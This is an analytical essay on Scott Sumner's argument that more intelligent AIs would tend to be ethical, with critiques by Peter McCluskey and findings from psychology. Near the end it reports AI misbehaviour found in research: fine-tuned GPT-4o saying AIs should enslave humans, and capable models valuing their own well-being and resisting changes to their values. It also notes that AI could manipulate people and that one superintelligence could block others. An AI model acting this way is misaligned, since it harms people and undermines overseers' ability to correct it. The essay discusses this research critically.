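Sumner warns economists never to reason from a price change in problems like this, because the effects depend on why the price changed. A price can rise because buyers want more of something, in which case people buy more of it, or because sellers offer less, in which case people buy less. In *July 2026 links*, Sumner (2026) applied this to housing, asking whether President Trump wanted to make houses more expensive through zoning restrictions, which make Americans poorer, or through free trade and skilled immigration, which make them richer.

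The real interest rate is the price of borrowing, so the maxim should apply to it too, although this is an inference and no remark by Sumner on AI risk and interest rates is known. A rise in the 30-year rate to 8 percent would not by itself show that investors feared extinction. Rates would rise both if people stopped saving because they expected to die and if companies rushed to borrow for an AI boom, but investment would fall in the first case and rise in the second. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which technology companies' heavy spending on AI implies high expected growth, with a lot of uncertainty around it. That spending looks more like a sign of a boom than of expected extinction.

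Sumner doubts that the boom will be very large. In July 2026 he predicted, "We will not see double-digit growth in real GDP," because productivity can rise very quickly in software while vast sectors of the economy change slowly. He did not cite a market for this, but bond prices support his prediction. Under the assumptions used earlier, growth of 10 percent a year would require a real interest rate of 11 percent. His forecast has little bearing on P(doom), since an AI could be dangerous without first raising productivity in slow-changing sectors such as hotels and restaurants.

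Sumner made his clearest statement about AI and markets in May 2024, when he considered at Econlib whether an AI could run monetary policy. He preferred to leave it to a market. If AIs turned out to be better forecasters, traders would use them and prices would reflect their forecasts, so no single AI would be smarter than a market full of smart people and even smarter AIs. A reader told him that no coming breakthrough in AI could handle a task like monetary policy, and Sumner replied that this had been his impression too. By July 2026 he was publishing long arguments about the 2008 recession written by Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and had conceded one of its points about fiscal policy.

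In the 2024 post he also said that market forecasts can't settle a question such as whether the death penalty makes society better off, because no later data will show who was right. Extinction would be a perfectly clear outcome, but a trader who had predicted it could not collect on the bet, even if that trader were a brilliant AI acting for human clients.

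## 2025 and 2026: would a superintelligence be ethical?

Sumner's own case against doom is about ethics rather than markets. He made it twice in 2025 at LessOnline, a conference for bloggers in Berkeley, California, first briefly in a public conversation with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, and at greater length in a 76-minute debate with Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts a podcast about AI risk. Doom Debates released the debate on June 18 as *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). Shapira introduced it by calling Sumner's P(doom) "pretty low". In a later interview, *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, Shapira gave a much higher figure for himself.

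Shapira asks his guests where they get off the "Doom Train", meaning which claim in the argument for doom they reject. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) claimed that a godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first ones, and that even aligned ones would produce a lethal equilibrium. Sumner got off about halfway through their conversation, when they turned to ethics. He thinks more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical, so an unaligned AI might treat people well.

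Sumner's claim is about what brilliant minds usually want, so it doesn't strictly contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about what they could want. A few brilliant villains would not refute his claim. But his examples are human, and a commenter on *Free agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that any two people have a lot in common that an AI need not share. Human values could therefore be far from arbitrary even if the values of intelligent agents in general are arbitrary. The commenter thought that a society made up entirely of high-functioning sociopaths would probably not make moral progress toward liberalism.

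### Rorty and the Nazis

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor Blog, described and criticized Sumner's reasoning in *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025). He thought it sounded a lot like moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, a superintelligence might discover moral facts the way it discovers facts of physics. But McCluskey understood Sumner to be following the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected the usual kind of moral realism. Rorty thought that people call a belief true when it holds up in their community's continuing discussion, and that they have no outside standard to check it against. On this account, a moral claim can be true, but only in a sense that depends on a society and its history.

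The discussion is presumably not over, so people today are probably still making moral mistakes. A wiser AI might correct those mistakes, whereas an AI that shared its makers' values would keep them. Sumner concluded that an unaligned AI is likely to have better ethics than an aligned one. He argued, for example, that an AI built by Nazis would empathize with Jews more if it escaped its makers' control than if it held Nazi values.

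Relying on Rorty is risky for an optimist, because he didn't think anything guaranteed that the discussion would go well. In *Consequences of Pragmatism* (1982), he quoted Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that if people established fascism after his death, fascism would then be the truth of man. Superintelligences might discuss morality mainly with one another. If they settled on a morality that had no place for humans, then on Rorty's account humans would have no neutral standard by which to prove them wrong.

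Nazi Germany is also an obvious counterexample to the idea that intelligence improves ethics. It was one of the best-educated countries in the world. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates. When the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to the leaders on trial at Nuremberg, Hermann Göring scored 138, and even the lowest scorer, the propagandist Julius Streicher, was above average at 106.

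In the debate, Sumner and Shapira discussed the Nazis as a historical outlier. One exception doesn't overturn a trend, but Cambodia is another. Khieu Samphan, its head of state under the Khmer Rouge, had a doctorate in economics from Paris.

A trend is less comforting when a single exception could kill everyone. If each superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of being ethical, independently of the others, and companies build twelve, the chance that at least one is unethical is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. The harm it could do would depend on the other eleven. The Nazis lost to a much stronger alliance, and a bad superintelligence might lose to good ones in the same way, unless it came first and kept the others from being built.

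### Is an unaligned AI the better bet?

McCluskey thought the Nazi example was partly right but probably depended on contradictions within Nazi morality. A Nazi who hated Jews because he blamed them for Germany's defeat in 1918 was wrong about the facts. A superintelligence would discover the mistake, and the hatred might disappear along with the false belief. But a Nazi who simply wanted his own people to have the land and everyone else to be gone need not have been wrong about any fact, and more intelligence would only have helped him get what he wanted.

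The example also makes an unaligned AI look better than it would in most other cases. Suppose an unaligned AI has some probability p of treating everyone well and otherwise kills everyone. For a Jew under Nazi rule, an AI aligned with its makers means death, so the unaligned one is the better bet whenever p is above zero. Now suppose the makers live in a modern democracy, and an AI with their values would give people a future 80 percent as good as a morally perfect one. The unaligned AI is the better bet only if p is above 80 percent. People who think their own society is much better than Nazi Germany therefore need to be far more confident that an unaligned AI would be kind before they should prefer it.

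Another option is to build an AI that starts from human values and can improve on them. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, an AI that would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called their coherent extrapolated volition. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger thinks this would be much better than locking in current values. That is close to Sumner's point about moral mistakes, but Bentham's Bulldog would hand over the decisions only once the AIs were aligned, coherent and well tested.

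### Who stays in the moral circle

McCluskey had already answered Sumner's shorter remarks to Soares in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), posted two days after the Shapira debate came out. He split Sumner's optimism into two claims. The first is that the world will belong to entities that cooperate, partly because their ethics are at least as advanced as ours. McCluskey gave this a probability of more than 90 percent, and noted that the pattern goes back to single-celled organisms joining together into larger ones. He was much less sure of the second claim, that these entities will cooperate with humans. Entities can cooperate very well with each other without helping outsiders, as the cells of a wolf do without helping sheep.

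The doubtful claim depends on the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. The circle has widened over the centuries in the direction people now favor, but they are judging by their current standards, which would make a passing fad look about as good as a lasting improvement. Economic progress is easier to verify because GDP and life expectancy are fairly objective. McCluskey's own example of a doubtful change was that adults let children wander much less than when he was young. The children are safer but perhaps less happy, rather like zoo animals, and he could easily imagine an AI treating adults the same way.

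To compare minds of very different abilities, Sumner suggested looking at how people treat cats and chickens. He had the impression that greater intelligence hasn't made people kinder to either, while greater wealth has helped a little. Most people know about the ethical objections to factory farming and still shop based on price.

The figures on chickens are worse than he implied. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counted about 6.6 billion chickens slaughtered in 1961 and more than 75 billion in 2022, a rise from roughly two per person to more than nine. People became richer and better educated over those sixty years, and their higher incomes led them to eat more chicken. The European Union banned the barest battery cages for hens in 2012, so wealth may have improved the treatment of some birds while greatly increasing the number that people raise and kill.

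Two readers thought McCluskey had been too generous. One suggested that ants, or microscopic animals called rotifers, would be a better comparison than chickens. The other pointed out that humans and animals share a history of evolving as competitors and as members of social groups. People recognize this, which is why children grow up with stories about talking animals. An AI would lack that history, so the human trend did not reassure this reader.

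In *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics*, McCluskey proposed a reason why the circle grows. People sometimes mistreat animals because cheap animal products help their children prosper, and they need to do this less as they get richer. They sometimes protect animals to signal that they are generally cooperative. This signal became more valuable as people left small towns, where everyone knew them, and began to deal with strangers. It also works better with dogs than with octopuses, because kindness to a dog is easy to notice and the dog shows gratitude, so dogs get more care.

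He saw no obvious reason for a superintelligence to send such signals. One possible reason is that several superintelligences might need to trust one another, and kindness to humans could be evidence of good character. But an AI could prove more directly that it was trustworthy if it could show its rivals its code or let them test copies of it. If McCluskey's explanation is right, people became kinder partly because they couldn't read each other's minds, and AIs may not have that problem.

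### Can psychopaths feel empathy?

McCluskey also inferred from Sumner's view that if intelligence brings empathy, an intelligent person without empathy must lack some part of normal thinking. Psychopaths would be a good test of the theory, which implies that they are incapable of empathy. He quoted an answer from Perplexity, an AI search engine, that psychopaths can empathize but typically choose not to unless it serves their goals or somebody prompts them.

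A brain-imaging experiment supports most of this. Meffert and colleagues (2013) compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. Everyone watched short films of one hand touching another in loving, painful or unfriendly ways, and also felt similar touches. In most people, watching such a film activates some of the brain regions that are active when they feel the touch. This activation was weaker in the offenders. But when the experimenters told everyone to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the difference became much smaller.

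So the offenders seemed to have the ability but not to use it by default. The experiment was small, and brain activity on a scan is not the same as caring about someone. The second limitation counts against Sumner's view, because a mind can represent another's pain quite well without being moved to prevent it. A superintelligence would probably understand human feelings better than any person does, but that skill would be as useful for manipulating people as for helping them.

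Sumner could answer that psychopaths are rare and that most intelligent people empathize without being told to, but so do most other people. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) combined 143 studies of intelligence, psychopathy and related disorders, and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. Sumner would predict a negative correlation, but a correlation this small means that intelligence accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in psychopathy.

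### From 90 percent to a low P(doom)

McCluskey read Sumner as mainly opposing highly confident predictions of doom, and he largely agreed. He thought uncertainty about how moral circles will develop was probably enough to keep a sensible person's P(doom) below 90 percent. But he argued that getting to 50 percent or lower requires analyzing what goals AIs are likely to be trained to follow.

Suppose someone would put P(doom) at 90 percent if every unaligned superintelligence were ruthless, and let s be the chance that an unaligned one is kind to humans. That person's P(doom) is then 0.9 × (1 − s). If s is 10 percent, P(doom) falls only to 81 percent. Getting it below 50 percent requires s to be above 44 percent, and getting it down to 5 percent requires s to be about 94 percent. The arithmetic therefore supports Sumner's argument as a good reply to near-certainty, but a low P(doom) requires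 either great confidence in the argument or other reasons for optimism, such as a belief that developers will succeed at alignment.

Experiments on language models give some evidence about how capability and training affect behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples were changed so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

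The extra training changed the model's apparent values much more than its intelligence. This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence leads to good ethics, at least for models at GPT-4o's level. A far more intelligent system might still think about such training and reject what it taught.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes to see how values change as models become more capable. The more capable models' preferences were more consistent and more similar to one another, as Sumner might hope if intelligent minds converge on the same ethics. But some of the shared preferences were strange. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The more capable models were also more opposed to having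 their values changed, so they might resist correction.

The models may have converged because their developers trained them on similar text. Hypothetical forced choices don't show what a model would do if it had the power to act. Since developers train their most capable models hardest to behave well, the behavior of those models, good or bad, can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

### Novels as moral training

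By July 2026 Sumner was giving a different explanation of moral progress. The *Financial Times* had described faith leaders, philosophers and technologists coming together over AI, but he doubted that philosophers and theologians could make AIs more ethical. He believed that humans had become more ethical by consuming "the narrative arts", and that if AIs became ethical it would be for the same reason. He thought this was "probably our only hope", though it might fail because AIs lack the emotional context that lets humans absorb ethical knowledge from great novels.

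This is gloomier than his position in the debate, and harder to reconcile with a low P(doom). If ethics depends on emotional context as well as intelligence, an AI could be brilliant and still lack what it needs to become good. That comes close to Yudkowsky's view. Sumner may think that humans could survive alongside an AI that wasn't ethical, or he may have become more worried since 2025. He has no known comment on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out three months after the debate. His opinion of AI's intelligence has risen. Sumner (2026), in *Not just a cheap date*, wrote that Fable impressed him more each time he dealt with it, and he praised its analogies and wordplay as well as its arguments.

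The idea about novels fits Rorty's views better than the idea about intelligence. In a 1993 lecture on human rights, Rorty argued that people had come to care about outsiders mainly by hearing sad and sentimental stories, such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, rather than by learning more or reasoning better. He added that people also need security, because those who feel threatened have little sympathy for strangers. A superintelligence that expected humans to switch it off might lack that security.

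Evidence that fiction improves readers is modest. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved people's ability to understand others by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. Psychopaths can have this ability too. The experiments covered only short periods of reading, though, while Sumner was thinking of a whole culture over centuries.

Language models have already trained on far more fiction than anyone could read in a lifetime, and researchers have begun to test whether stories about AI affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different mixtures of text. When they added many invented documents about AIs behaving well, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 45 to 9 percent. Documents about AIs behaving badly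 raised it. Later training to make the models helpful and harmless weakened both effects but did not remove them. The documents were not great novels, and experiments on models this small can't show whether a superintelligence would adopt the values in such stories or only learn to say what its makers wanted to hear.
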